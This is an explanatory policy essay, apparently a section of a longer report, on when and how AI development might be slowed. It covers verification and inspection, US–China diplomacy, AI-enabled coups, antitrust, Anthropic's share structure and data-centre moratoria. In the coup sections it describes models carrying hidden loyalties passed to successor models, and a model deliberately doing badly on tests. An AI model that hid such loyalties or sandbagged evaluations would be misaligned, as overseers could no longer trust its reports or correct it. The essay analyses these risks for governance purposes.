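Whether scientists have reached a consensus depends on who is counted and how many must agree. In a 2023 survey that Scher and colleagues cite, 38% of respondents from top AI conferences saw at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if AI came to outperform people at everything. If consensus required nine in ten researchers to put the risk below 10%, that 38% could block development by themselves. If it required only a simple majority, the ban might never have started. Counting only specialists in AI safety would give more weight to people who understand the problem, but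 many of them chose the field because they were already worried.

A workable version would name the panel and its voting rule before the ban begins, while nobody knows which rule will favour their side. It would also require new evidence, not just a change of opinion, because companies that stand to gain billions of dollars would have a strong incentive to fund sympathetic experts.

Public buy-in is a different kind of test because the public can't certify that a model is safe, but it can decide whether the remaining risk is worth taking. The MIRI draft gives a vote only to the American and Chinese governments, and it is hard to see why two countries should decide for the rest of the world when the danger would affect everyone. A global referendum isn't realistic. Each member country's legislature could vote instead, though in countries without free elections the result would reveal little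 about what the public wanted.

### Whether inspectors are enough

In their July 2026 letter, the employees asked for work on the tools needed to slow AI down. In *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are*, Choussat and Khoja (2026) reply that governments don't need new tools. They propose "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's leading AI companies. Inspectors could read internal messages, code and records of computing jobs, question staff and examine the data centres, but they couldn't change anything.

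AI companies already log most of the information inspectors would need, so governments could set up inspections quickly. Inspectors could enforce a ban on large training runs as well as fairly subtle rules, such as a limit on how long AI agents may work alone. Choussat and Khoja point out that American and Soviet inspectors counted warheads at each other's bases without futuristic technology.

Reading an AI company's code reveals how to build its systems, whereas inspectors can count warheads without learning how to make them. Choussat and Khoja answer that rivals can already steal most of these secrets through spies, hacking or staff who change jobs. They are partly right, but governments rarely hand over secrets just because somebody might steal them. Whole-lab inspection would show the Chinese government the kind of evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's public assessment.

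New tools could make inspection less revealing. In *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack (2025) finds workable ways to check some agreements but expects research to reduce the expense and security concerns. For example, a device attached to a chip might confirm that the chip was running an existing model without revealing what the model was doing. The Institute for Progress wants the US government and industry to build and test such tools together, including in a fully verifiable data centre. The MIRI draft cites an estimate that chips secure enough to monitor remotely are two to five years away, and provides for on-site inspectors until then.

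In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman points out that even with good verification tools, each country would have to trust the monitoring devices, the inspectors and the other side's first declaration of its chips. Friedman adds that Plan A's own assessment lists much of the core verification work as not started or not on track.

The access inspectors need depends on the rule. According to the AI Futures Project, countries could enforce a ban on all large-scale AI research with chip declarations and physical visits, without reading each other's code. Under Plan A, inspectors would need much deeper access to distinguish permitted from forbidden research. A full halt could therefore start sooner than careful pacing, even though companies would have to give up more.

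Neither approach deals well with chips that nobody has found. Choussat and Khoja would compare manufacturers' sales records with declared chips, then check satellite images and electricity use. The AI Futures Project estimates that China could still divert 0.1% to 1.4% of the world's AI computing power without giving the United States clear proof. A comment on *Additional research for Plan A* gives the median as 1.5 million H100-equivalents, before allowing for the chance of detection. At the efficiency the MIRI draft assumes, that many chips could complete a banned run of 10^24 operations in about 11 minutes, though a real project would be less efficient.

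### What China has said

China has publicly supported cooperation on AI but has not endorsed a halt. After President Trump met President Xi in Beijing in May 2026, Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the two countries "should work together to promote the development and governance of AI". The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing* reports that Guo also confirmed plans for a dialogue between the two governments. A Fudan University account presents the summit as a step towards "strategic stability" and a more pragmatic approach to AI.

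The American description was narrower. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke of a protocol to keep AI models away from "nonstate actors", according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. His statement is weak evidence that either country would accept limits on its own companies, because a government can want to keep AI from terrorists while building it as fast as possible.

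In September the two governments agreed on a hotline for AI incidents, one of the steps the MIRI researchers had said governments could take immediately. A hotline could keep an accident like the Hugging Face break-in from being mistaken for a deliberate attack, but it doesn't limit what either country builds.

Chinese commentators have been more suspicious than the foreign ministry. Before Xi's planned September visit to Washington, Asia Times reported that state media and commentators thought the United States wanted talks because it feared losing its lead. One Chinese criticism is that American calls for restraint are a "Cold War tactic". This suspicion is easy to understand, since Washington already uses export controls on chips to try to slow Chinese AI without slowing its own.

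Plan A expects China to accept a deal partly because China is losing the race and would welcome an enforced tie. The offer is much less attractive if Chinese leaders agree with the commentators who think China is gaining. They might still accept limits out of concern about losing control of AI. An offer that restricted American companies first would test this better than another general statement about cooperation.

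### If one side cheats

Critics often object that a halt helps whoever breaks it. A reader of the AI Futures Project's blog argues that China would gain by signing Plan A and running a secret project, even if the project failed, because the agreement would still slow the United States.

One reply is that slower American progress also slows anyone who copies it. Chinese companies learn from American research, and some train their models on the outputs of American ones. A secret Chinese project might soon catch up with the American models, which would no longer be improving, but it would then have nothing new to copy. If 60% of its earlier progress had come from copying (an invented figure), an advance that used to take a year would now take two and a half. It would probably take longer still, because the project could use only hidden chips.

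This reply only partly answers the objection. A secret project would still make progress while everyone else had stopped, so the delay is useful mainly because it gives inspectors more time to find the project. Plan A would give them less extra time because it makes most new research public, and a secret project could copy it.

The reply also applies only to a country that is behind. Chinese officials have to consider that an American company might cheat, and a company at the frontier doesn't need to copy anyone. China would have to rely on inspections to catch it, and under the MIRI draft the United States could veto them.

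## Concentration of power as a reason to slow

The MIRI draft would let two governments control the pace of AI worldwide, while an agreement between companies would leave it to a few executives. Either arrangement could reduce the risk that people lose control of AI but raise the risk that a small group uses AI to control everyone else. *AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), a report from Forethought, describes how that could happen. If the report is right, a large enough lead in AI could be a reason to slow down even if the models do exactly what their owners want.

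### How a few people could seize a country

The report concerns AI that outperforms the best human experts in fields such as weapons design, hacking and political strategy. Military and other elites carried out more than 200 successful coups between 1950 and 2010. Few were in mature democracies, where soldiers usually stay loyal to democratic institutions. AI could weaken that protection in three ways.

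A head of state could replace people with loyal AI systems, which would not refuse orders or go on strike. The systems wouldn't have to replace everyone, because a small force can be enough to take power. In 1967, 60 troops overthrew the president of Dahomey, now Benin.

A model could have a hidden loyalty, appearing to obey the law while secretly serving one person. If a company's research were done by AI systems that obeyed only the chief executive, the chief executive could tell them to build such a loyalty into the next model. That model would pass it on to later ones, including those that run military robots. In 2025 this would have been very hard to do unnoticed, because people would have had to do a lot of the technical work. With automated research, the work would no longer need the people who might have noticed.

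Davidson estimates a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, better software alone would produce three years of progress at recent rates within the first four months. A company four months ahead would then have exclusive access to AI as far ahead of its rivals' as ChatGPT was of GPT-2, a much weaker model from about three years earlier. The company could use that AI to hack many military systems at once or to win power through propaganda and legal loopholes.

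*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) adds an economic version, in which a company or country uses a temporary lead to buy up scarce minerals or sites for power stations before others realise their value.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) offers a good test for such arguments. Concentrated power is not a catastrophe in itself, so the argument has to explain how it becomes harmful and why the usual means of correction fail. The argument about replacing soldiers passes easily, because the soldiers were the means of correction. But it depends on armies deploying many robots, which gives people time to object. Exclusive access could come much sooner, since companies already use unreleased models for research. The weakness of the argument about exclusive access is that nobody knows how much better than people AI could become at politics, as Davidson and colleagues acknowledge.

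### Remedies other than slowing

The report's remedies do not include slowing AI development. Davidson and colleagues want developers to train models to obey the law and to refuse to help anyone insert hidden loyalties. Independent auditors would look for such loyalties, with access to training data and code. In one experiment, teams with access to a model's training data discovered its hidden objective, while a team that could only question the model did not. Davidson and colleagues also want governments to buy military AI from several suppliers and ensure that no single person could command enough of it to stage a coup.

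Some of the report's proposals come close to a trigger. Regulators could require approval before certain dangerous developments, and outside evaluators would test a model before even its developer used it, in case it was too dangerous to use at all. The report also says safeguards must be in place by the time AI can meaningfully help with a coup. It doesn't propose a halt if that capability arrives first, which seems a gap, because it expects the capability to arrive quickly.

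Existing rules barely cover concentration of power. It is missing from the twelve company policies that METR compared, from California's definition of catastrophic risk, and from the articles of the MIRI draft. It is also not one of the EU Code's four compulsory risks, although the Code's wider search for risks, such as threats to fundamental rights, could cover a seizure of power.

The nearest provision is probably Anthropic's recommendation that developers whose models can automate research have controls that even a chief executive could not bypass. Such controls would make hidden loyalties much harder to insert, but Anthropic doesn't promise to stop if it lacks them.

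### A trigger based on a company's lead

A trigger for exclusive access might look like this, with numbers chosen only for illustration:

- **Quantity:** how far a company's strongest internal model is ahead of the best model that independent outsiders can use, in months of progress at the 2025 rate.
- **Threshold:** a lead of more than six months that lasts for more than 30 days.
- **Judge:** a panel chosen by all the main parties in the legislature, using evidence from embedded evaluators.
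- **Required response:** the company stops using the model to develop stronger ones.
- **Exit condition:** the lead falls below six months, or approved outsiders have had access to the model for 30 days.

A simple time limit would be easier to check, but it would allow a much larger lead when AI speeds up progress, which is when the limit is most needed. Suppose a company releases every model 90 days after finishing it. At the ordinary pace of progress, it stays three months ahead of the public. If AI produces three years of progress in four months, nine times the ordinary pace, the same 90 days put the company ahead by 27 months of ordinary progress.

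Measuring the lead is much harder than counting days. On the invented capability index used earlier, a six-month lead is 8 points and the error in the difference between two scores is about 4.2 points, so the true lead could be anywhere from about three to nine months. A model could also be slightly ahead overall but far ahead in hacking. A model with a hidden loyalty could deliberately do badly on the tests.

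Equal access to a model doesn't give people equal power, either. OpenAI's o1 scored about 20% on a mathematics competition with little computing power and about 80% with much more. An auditor with a few hundred chips could do far less with a model than a company running the same model on a million. The panel would therefore have to consider how many chips each party has, as well as the model's test scores.

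Sharing a model with more people also makes misuse more likely. Davidson and colleagues would therefore set different access rules for each capability. They would share political strategy capabilities widely, give hacking tools first to people who defend critical systems, and let employees and auditors use the models that do AI research. They would keep military capabilities restricted and have several government bodies oversee them. This is sensible, but one model may have all four capabilities, and the developer would have to separate them reliably.

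Choosing the judge is just as difficult. Heads of state are among the most likely leaders of an AI-enabled coup, so the executive branch shouldn't be the only judge. A panel from several parties would be safer but slower. It would also need a rule for deadlock, and the sensible default is to make the company wait.

### Keeping the strongest models inside companies

The debate inside Anthropic and OpenAI makes this trigger less hypothetical. According to Mills, some people want frontier models to stay within the top companies, which would let outsiders benefit through products for business, science and mathematics. This would make the models harder for criminals to misuse, but almost everyone else would also lose access.

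How much that matters depends on the task. An Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased version of Claude to prove the Riemann hypothesis, which had been open for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can study the proof without the model. But if a company used such a model to plan its lobbying or find flaws in a government's computers, others would need a comparable model to defend themselves.

*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) argues that a deliberate coup is easier when governments don't oversee internal models, because it can proceed quickly and in secret. The paper adds that power could shift without anyone planning it if governments came to depend on a company's AI for critical operations. The summaries of internal risk assessments that California receives don't have to cover a seizure of power.

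The balance of power suffers most when a company keeps its models internal while continuing to train stronger ones, because its lead over everyone else can keep growing. If the company also stopped training, its lead would shrink as others caught up. So the safety argument for withholding a model is also, to some extent, an argument for pausing development of its successors. Some of the employees Mills spoke to feared that executives would choose profits over safety, which is another reason not to let executives alone decide how long a model stays internal.

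### How slowing can protect the companies in front

A slowdown could also concentrate power itself. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023) warned that governments trying to reduce AI risks might turn to intense surveillance and keep AI "in the hands of a trusted minority". Davidson and colleagues note that a leading company could lobby for restrictions on its competitors to protect its lead. Whether a slowdown has this effect depends largely on the rule that imposes it.

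| Rule | Likely effect on the leader's advantage |
|---|---|
| A ceiling on what any model can do | Shrinks, because rivals can catch up with the ceiling |
| The same limit on yearly growth for everyone | Stays about the same |
| A cap on the share of computing power used for research | Stays about the same among large companies, but grows over start-ups |
| A ban on releasing new models but not on training them | Grows over the public |

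A cap on the share of chips a company can use for research puts start-ups at a disadvantage because they have few customers to serve with the rest. Suppose a large company has a million chips and uses 64% of them for research, while a start-up has 20,000 and uses 95%. The large company has about 34 times as many research chips. If a law caps both at 15%, the large company has 50 times as many, and it can earn money from its remaining chips. Exempting small companies, as California does from its strictest duties, would solve this, although a large company might then fund several small ones to do its research.

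Any rule that requires approval gives officials some power to reward friends and punish critics, even if they must meet deadlines and give written reasons for their decisions.

But even without a slowdown, rising costs could leave only a few frontier developers, and self-improving AI could put one of them far ahead. If Davidson's 40% estimate is even roughly right, a few months of unrestricted progress could concentrate power more than years of badly designed licensing. The worry about incumbents is therefore a much stronger reason to prefer ceilings and exemptions for start-ups than to reject every slowdown.

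### When rivals agree to slow down

Competition law is meant to stop large companies from jointly controlling a market, which complicates things for companies that want to slow down together. On September 12, 2026, Amodei called for the industry to slow down. Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that all four of the biggest AI companies had endorsed a slower pace within about nine hours.

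Six days later, four people who pay for AI subscriptions sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's SpaceXAI in federal court in California. They argue that an agreement to slow development makes their subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*). They accept that each company may slow down by itself, but object to companies that "substitute collective restraint for individual accountability". They want to represent subscribers across the country.

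The lawsuit treats the July letter from AI company employees as an early part of the coordination. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company had helped shape the letter's wording. But the employees were asking the government to act, and American courts generally protect companies that jointly ask for a law. Public support for an essay is also weak evidence of an agreement, since the essay didn't settle how much anyone would slow down.

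A more useful agreement would carry more legal risk. If the four companies each promised to use no more than 15% of their computing power for research, everyone could check whether they kept the promise, but the agreement would look much more like a cartel. Good intentions might not protect it, since in 1978 the US Supreme Court rejected a similar defence from an engineers' association, which had argued that competitive bidding would endanger public safety.

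Amodei anticipated this problem and asked the government to mediate such talks "or at least enable" them. A law imposing the cap directly would be better still, because the companies would not be making the rule themselves. If Congress chose to exempt voluntary agreements, the exemption should cover only published safety limits, exclude agreements on prices and customers, and have an expiry date. Otherwise companies could describe almost any convenient restriction as a safety measure.

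The same laws offer less protection against a single company that pulls ahead. Davidson and colleagues point out that a monopoly is legal in the United States if the company hasn't behaved anti-competitively, and that complex antitrust cases often take years. An intelligence explosion could be over before such a case reaches its first hearing.

### Who controls Anthropic

If the law can't move fast enough, much depends on who inside a company can overrule its leaders. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, describes an unusual arrangement for this.

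| Group | What it controls |
|---|---|
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election of most of the board |
| Seven co-founders, through one special share | 50.1% of the vote on most other matters, including the remaining directors |
| Public shareholders | At most 49.9% of that vote |
| Other employees, through their own class of shares | A vote on certain limited matters |

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, explains how the founders' control could lapse. If most of them can't agree, their share votes in the same proportions as the public's. Their share disappears once the company that holds it has had fewer than three founders for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date. Its members include Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. One of its five seats was empty in October.

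This structure makes it easier for Anthropic to slow down, because shareholders who wanted faster growth couldn't force the founders to pursue it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, nonetheless concluded from the filing that Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators on its own but would otherwise slow down only if the whole industry did. That was slightly too pessimistic, since a month later the company announced its 14-day waiting period and a six-week delay without waiting for its rivals.

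The trust would be a better judge of a power-based trigger than the chief executive, because its members have no financial stake in the company. But it isn't fully independent of the people it would judge. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023) describes an early design in which a large majority of stockholders could override the trustees, with the required majority growing over time. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) noted in early October that the trust agreement wasn't public. After reading the later filing, Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could still overrule the trust.

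An attempt to misuse a far stronger model would probably start with someone at the top of the company, so it is an important weakness if the trust's powers can be changed without outside approval. Requiring a court or regulator to approve any change would help, especially if employees' influence declined as AI took over their work.

### Whether a decider will list its own power

Most lists of triggers concern dangers from someone other than the people adopting them. Companies list what their customers and models might do, but rarely what their executives might. The July version of the FRONTIER Act excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The MIRI draft would let the United States and China veto inspections of their own sites. There may be a good reason for each exception, but together they leave out the people best placed to seize power.

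Anthropic's founders have each pledged to give away 80% of their shares, yet the special share would let them keep their say in the controlling vote even if they gave away 98%. They may sincerely believe that their control protects the company's mission, which would make them unlikely to list that control as a danger.

Davidson and colleagues are more hopeful because nobody yet knows who will be able to seize power, which gives even powerful leaders a reason to accept limits now. If five companies have equal chances of pulling ahead, each has an 80% chance of being left behind. This argument works only while the race is close, because a company that is clearly winning has much less to fear from the others.

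It may be more realistic to ask each decider to list another's power, rather than its own, as a reason to slow AI, because then none would have to admit that it was dangerous itself. An AI company could refuse, in its contracts, to supply a government with military systems that obey one person, and the government couldn't change those terms alone. A legislature could limit how far ahead of everyone else a company's internal models may get.

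## Jobs, electricity and public consent in the data-centre moratorium proposals

Most lists of triggers leave out unemployment, electricity bills and concentration of power. In 2026, though, these harms became leading grounds for halting construction of the data centres that AI runs on. The broadest proposal is a federal bill from Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, a Democrat from New York. The Office of Bernie Sanders' *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act* describes the bill as "a reasonable pause to the development of AI", so the sponsors want to slow the technology as well as the construction.

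### What the federal bill would stop

The text of the bill, the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), covers two kinds of site. One is any site that companies use to develop or run AI models "at scale", a phrase the bill doesn't define. The other is a site that can draw more than 20 megawatts and has the dense power supply or liquid cooling typical of AI chips. From the day the bill became law, nobody could start or continue building or upgrading such a site. The moratorium would last until Congress had passed one or more laws that:

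1. require the government to approve AI products before their release;
2. prevent job displacement and share the industry's wealth with the public;
3. ensure that new data centres don't raise consumers' bills, harm the environment or receive subsidies, that they create union jobs, and that affected communities can reject them;
4. expressly end the moratorium.

Only the fourth condition would really bind, because a later Congress could repeal the moratorium without meeting the other three, which are best read as the sponsors' demands. Congress could meet some of these demands fairly easily, for example by taxing AI companies to share their wealth. But it is hard to imagine a law that actually prevented job displacement, since ordinary software displaces some jobs every year.

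The bill would be much easier to enforce than a rule about what models can do, because a large building site is hard to hide. The Energy Secretary could inspect sites and demand documents, and would publish quarterly reports on each data centre's electricity, water, noise and wages. To discourage companies from building abroad instead, the bill would ban exports of AI chips to countries without comparable laws.

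Sanders introduced the bill on March 25. It was unlikely to advance in either chamber, according to an Associated Press story published that day by PBS, *Ocasio-Cortez and Sanders push bill to impose AI data center moratorium* (2026). The House version, introduced in June, has nine cosponsors, according to the Office of Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez's *Ocasio-Cortez Introduces House Version of the AI Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026).

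The moratorium bill's prospects have improved since Democrats won both chambers in November. Two weeks after the election, a group of current and incoming House Democrats urged Congress to pass it, according to Times Republican's *Some US House Dems urge a national moratorium* (2026). Republican senator Josh Hawley has also called for a moratorium, as Newsweek's *Who are Josh Hawley's allies in national data center moratorium?* (2026) reports. But the bill will lapse on January 3, like any other pending bill, and President Trump, whose administration wants more data centres, could veto a new version.

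### State moratoria in New York, Texas and Maine

| | New York | Texas | Maine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acted | Governor Kathy Hochul, in July 2026 | Governor Greg Abbott, in September 2026 | The legislature |
| What it stops | Some state environmental permits for sites of 50 megawatts or more | State environmental permits for data-centre projects | Approvals for sites above 20 megawatts |
| What ends it | A finished study of environmental impacts | State reviews of power and water use | A date in late 2027 |
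| Status | In force | Ended by November 16 | Vetoed in April |

New York's order was the first statewide moratorium. ISOC LIVE's *New York State E.O. 62* summarises its grounds, including water use, noise, strain on the grid and the risk that ordinary customers will pay for equipment nobody needs. For example, if a utility spends $400 million on lines for a data centre, the developer then cancels the project, and two million customers split the bill equally, each pays $200.

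The order has large gaps. It exempts sites used mainly for research, education, manufacturing or medical care. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026) points out that it also doesn't affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can go ahead. The state legislature had passed a bill with a lower threshold of 20 megawatts, but Hochul had not signed it by August, according to Foley & Lardner's *New York Just Pressed Pause on Large Data Center Permitting* (2026).

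The exit condition is odd because the pause ends when the study is finished, regardless of the results. Hochul expects the study to take about a year, but the order sets no deadline, so a slow agency could prolong the pause even if data centres proved harmless. It would make more sense to end the pause when the state adopts the rules it is already drafting on who pays for grid upgrades.

In Texas, Abbott had said that the state would issue no permits until the grid operator and the water board had finished their reviews. Mesa (2026) reports in *Greg Abbott lifts Texas data center pause after Gina Hinojosa win* that an automated system kept approving construction anyway, and that the environmental agency later suspended 17 of those approvals. Abbott lost the election on November 3. Ten days later, his office told the agency that the grid operator had finished gathering information, and permits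 resumed. The operator planned to publish its findings on December 10.

Abbott's office treated collecting the data as completing the review. Abbott had set the stated condition for ending the pause, and he also decided when it was met. If the order had required the state to publish the findings first, the pause would have lasted at least three weeks longer. Gina Hinojosa, who beat Abbott and had predicted that he would lift the pause after the election, takes office on January 19. She has promised a new moratorium until the legislature passes protections.

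Maine's bill had the clearest end point, a fixed date. Governor Janet Mills vetoed it, although she broadly supported a moratorium (Mak and Jones (2026), in *Maine Gov. Mills vetoes data center moratorium bill*). Insurance Journal's *Maine Governor Blocks First State Freeze on New Data Centers* (2026) describes how governors must weigh these harms against millions of dollars in investment and tax revenue.

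Senator Raphael Warnock has suggested a better way for Georgia to end the moratorium, which is to lift it for individual projects that don't raise bills or cause pollution. Developers who meet those conditions could then build without waiting for others to meet them.

### How strong the evidence of harm is

In November 2026 the International Energy Agency projected that the world's data centres would use 1,000 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030 under current stated policies. They used about 485 terawatt-hours in 2025, according to Enlit World's *AI and data centre electricity use continue to surge, IEA finds*, so the projection implies growth of about 16% a year. Asianet Newsable's *IEA Sees $4 Trillion In Data Center-Related Investment By 2030* reports that AI facilities account for about three quarters of the increase. Data centres would still use only about 3% of the world's electricity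 in 2030.

Whether a family in Texas will pay more for electricity depends on how many data centres share its grid and who pays for the new lines, which a global total can't show. Developers' requests to connect to the grid are a poor guide too. *Texas Lifts Short-Lived Data Center Moratorium Despite Clear Public Opposition* (Hawking, 2026) puts the requests in Texas at 474 gigawatts. The agency's projection for the whole world in 2030 works out to an average of about 114 gigawatts, so developers will never build most of what they have requested in Texas. A trigger based on requests would exaggerate the danger, while one based on actual use might be met only after customers had paid for the lines.

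The evidence on jobs is weaker. Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026) reports that Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI from May 2023 to October 2026. That is about 5,000 a month, while US employers lay off or dismiss more than 1.5 million people in an ordinary month. The count could be too high, since a company may blame AI because it sounds better than falling sales, or too low, since a company may replace people with AI without mentioning it. It also leaves out graduates whom companies never hire because of AI.

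Goldman also estimates that construction work tied to data centres is 319,000 jobs above its trend. The difference of 111,000 between the two figures isn't the number of jobs AI has created, because they measure different things and building work is temporary. An electrician's job in Texas also doesn't help a copywriter laid off in Chicago. But the comparison is awkward for supporters of a moratorium, because a building halt would quickly put many of the construction jobs at risk and wouldn't bring back the jobs lost to AI, since existing models could keep doing that work.

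On jobs, the federal bill relies mostly on predictions. For example, its findings quote Dario Amodei's forecast that AI could displace half of entry-level white-collar jobs in one to five years. He may be right, and a good trigger takes effect before the worst has happened, but so far the national figures show nothing close to that level of displacement.

### An indirect brake on capabilities

Companies use data centres to train models, test new ideas and serve customers. Without new data centres, the companies' computing power would grow much more slowly, but their models would keep improving.

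Suppose a company doubles its computing power every year (an invented figure) while its algorithms improve threefold. Its effective compute grows sixfold a year, doubling about every 4.6 months. If a moratorium froze its computing power, effective compute would still triple each year, doubling about every 7.6 months. The slowdown might be greater than this, because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms, or smaller, because the bill doesn't define "upgrading". If a company could replace half its chips with new ones that did twice as much work on the same electricity, its computing power would grow by 50% in the same building.

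The company would also decide which work to cut. In Larsen and Dean's illustration, a company uses 64% of its computing power for capabilities research and 19% for customers. It could move ten percentage points from customers to research and do about 16% more research. A cap on research compute has the opposite effect, so it is a better way to slow capabilities. A moratorium might do more to slow job losses, since every AI agent needs chips to run.

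The state thresholds are far too high to stop frontier training. A 49-megawatt site, just below New York's limit, could hold about 35,000 H100 chips if each needed 1.4 kilowatts including cooling. At the efficiency the MIRI treaty draft assumes, the site could complete a training run of 10^26 operations in about 33 days. Developers can also build in another state. A pause on permits doesn't limit computing power until the blocked data centre would have opened, often more than a year later. The federal bill would have an effect sooner because it would stop work on half-built sites.

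### Why company lists leave out gradual harms

None of the twelve company policies that METR compared lists mass unemployment. OpenAI's criteria exclude most slow harms, and the company has also dropped persuasion from its list.

There are some good reasons for leaving unemployment off the list of triggers. Suppose an insurer replaces 400 claims staff over two years, using software that switches between three companies' models. It would be hard to decide which model had caused the job losses, or when it had crossed a threshold. If one developer paused, the insurer would use the other two companies' models. The government can also compensate the staff or pay for retraining, which it can't do for people killed by an engineered virus. A less respectable reason is that replacing paid work is a large part of what AI companies sell, so a trigger based on unemployment would penalise them for succeeding.

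These reasons show that an AI company is a poor judge of such harms, but the harms could still be large. If AI eliminated 0.5% of a country's remaining office jobs every month, no single month would look like a catastrophe, but about 26% of the jobs would be gone after five years. Governments regulate air pollution even though it is also gradual, comes from many firms and is hard to trace to one source.

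A trigger can work without proof of which model caused the damage. In 2019 the economist Claudia Sahm proposed that the US government send people money automatically when the unemployment rate, averaged over three months, rises half a percentage point above its low of the previous year. The rule applies whatever caused the rise. In today's labour force, half a point is about 850,000 people, or four times Goldman's count for the three and a half years. A version for AI could compare unemployment in the occupations most exposed to AI with unemployment in other occupations.

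Sahm's rule triggers payments instead of a halt, and money is usually the better remedy for lost income. It is also usually the better remedy for higher electricity bills. The economist Matt Hasan told Newsweek that a national moratorium was "a blunt and economically costly response" and that developers should pay the extra costs of supplying them with power. If they do, higher bills will no longer be much of a reason for a halt.

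But a remedy helps nobody until a government adopts it. The House passed a bill to protect consumers from data centres' energy costs, but Senate Democrats blocked it in September because they thought it didn't go far enough, according to CBS News' *Senate Democrats block House-passed data center bill aimed at addressing energy costs*. Such delays are the best argument for a moratorium, which gives companies that want to build data centres a strong reason to support a remedy. The Sanders bill weakens that incentive by keeping the moratorium in place until every remedy is adopted. A developer that had paid for its own power station would still have to wait for Congress to pass laws on employment and product approval.

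### What polls and votes can authorise

Public consent is a separate condition from harm. People can reasonably object to a huge change that nobody asked them about, even if it would turn out well for most of them. American opinion in 2026 was clearly wary:

| Poll | Respondents | Question | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC, published in October | US adults | Is AI developing too fast, about right or too slow? | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
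| Gallup, March | Americans | Do they favour or oppose an AI data centre in their area? | 7 in 10 opposed |
| NBC exit poll, November | Voters | How much did AI and data centres affect their vote for Congress? | 56% said they were a "crucial or major factor" |

The questions are paraphrased. The first poll is from Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), and Mesa reports the other two. Random sampling error is too small to overturn the majorities, since even a sample of 1,000 would have a margin of only about three points. It is harder to know what respondents wanted, because somebody who answers "too fast" might want a ban on superintelligence or just more testing, and a voter who cared about data centres might have wanted more of them.

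In the AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten adults also considered it extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many wanted it to protect workers (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*). Only about half gave the same importance to promoting innovation, and slightly fewer to competing with China. But people could call all of these important without choosing between them. For a moratorium, it would be more useful to ask whether people would still support it if it made AI services more expensive or helped China catch up.

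A poll like this gives legislators good reason to act and undermines any claim that the public has accepted the current pace. It can't set a threshold, establish that a model is safe, or give any official the legal power to stop anything. Polls would also be a poor condition for ending a halt, even under proposals that require public buy-in, because companies could meet it with a successful advertising campaign.

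Ballot measures have more authority, since voters decide on a specific text that often becomes law. On November 3, voters favoured limits on data centres in 40 of 41 local contests. *Voters favored limiting data center development* (Bonatesta, 2026) reports five full bans and twelve partial bans among the approved measures. By mid-November, voters had favoured limits in 46 of the year's 47 contests, with four more votes due in December (McCauley, 2026, *Voters have decided on 47 measures related to data centers in 2026*). These places aren't a random sample, because a town is much more likely to hold a vote if many of its residents are already angry about a planned data centre.

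Local votes are a good way to decide on local harms. Voters in Hollis, Maine, who decide on a moratorium on December 8, can keep noise and heavy water use out of their town, but they can't vote on models trained in Texas that might replace them at work. A town that welcomes a data centre for its tax revenue also can't consent on behalf of everyone affected by the models trained there. Only Congress could give that consent for the United States, and it doesn't represent people in other countries.

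### Metzinger's moratorium

Some philosophers think future AI systems could suffer, and nobody can ask for those systems' consent before they exist. In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), Thomas Metzinger proposed a global moratorium until 2050 on research that aims to create artificial consciousness or knowingly risks doing so. He worried that people might create conscious systems that suffer and copy them in huge numbers before anyone understood what was happening. The moratorium could change or end earlier as researchers learned more.

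The consciousness trigger lacks a measurable threshold, because scientists have no accepted test for consciousness in machines. The word "knowingly" is also a problem, because a developer that never investigated whether its models might be conscious could say it hadn't known of any risk. A workable version would have to require developers to investigate, using methods chosen by outside researchers.
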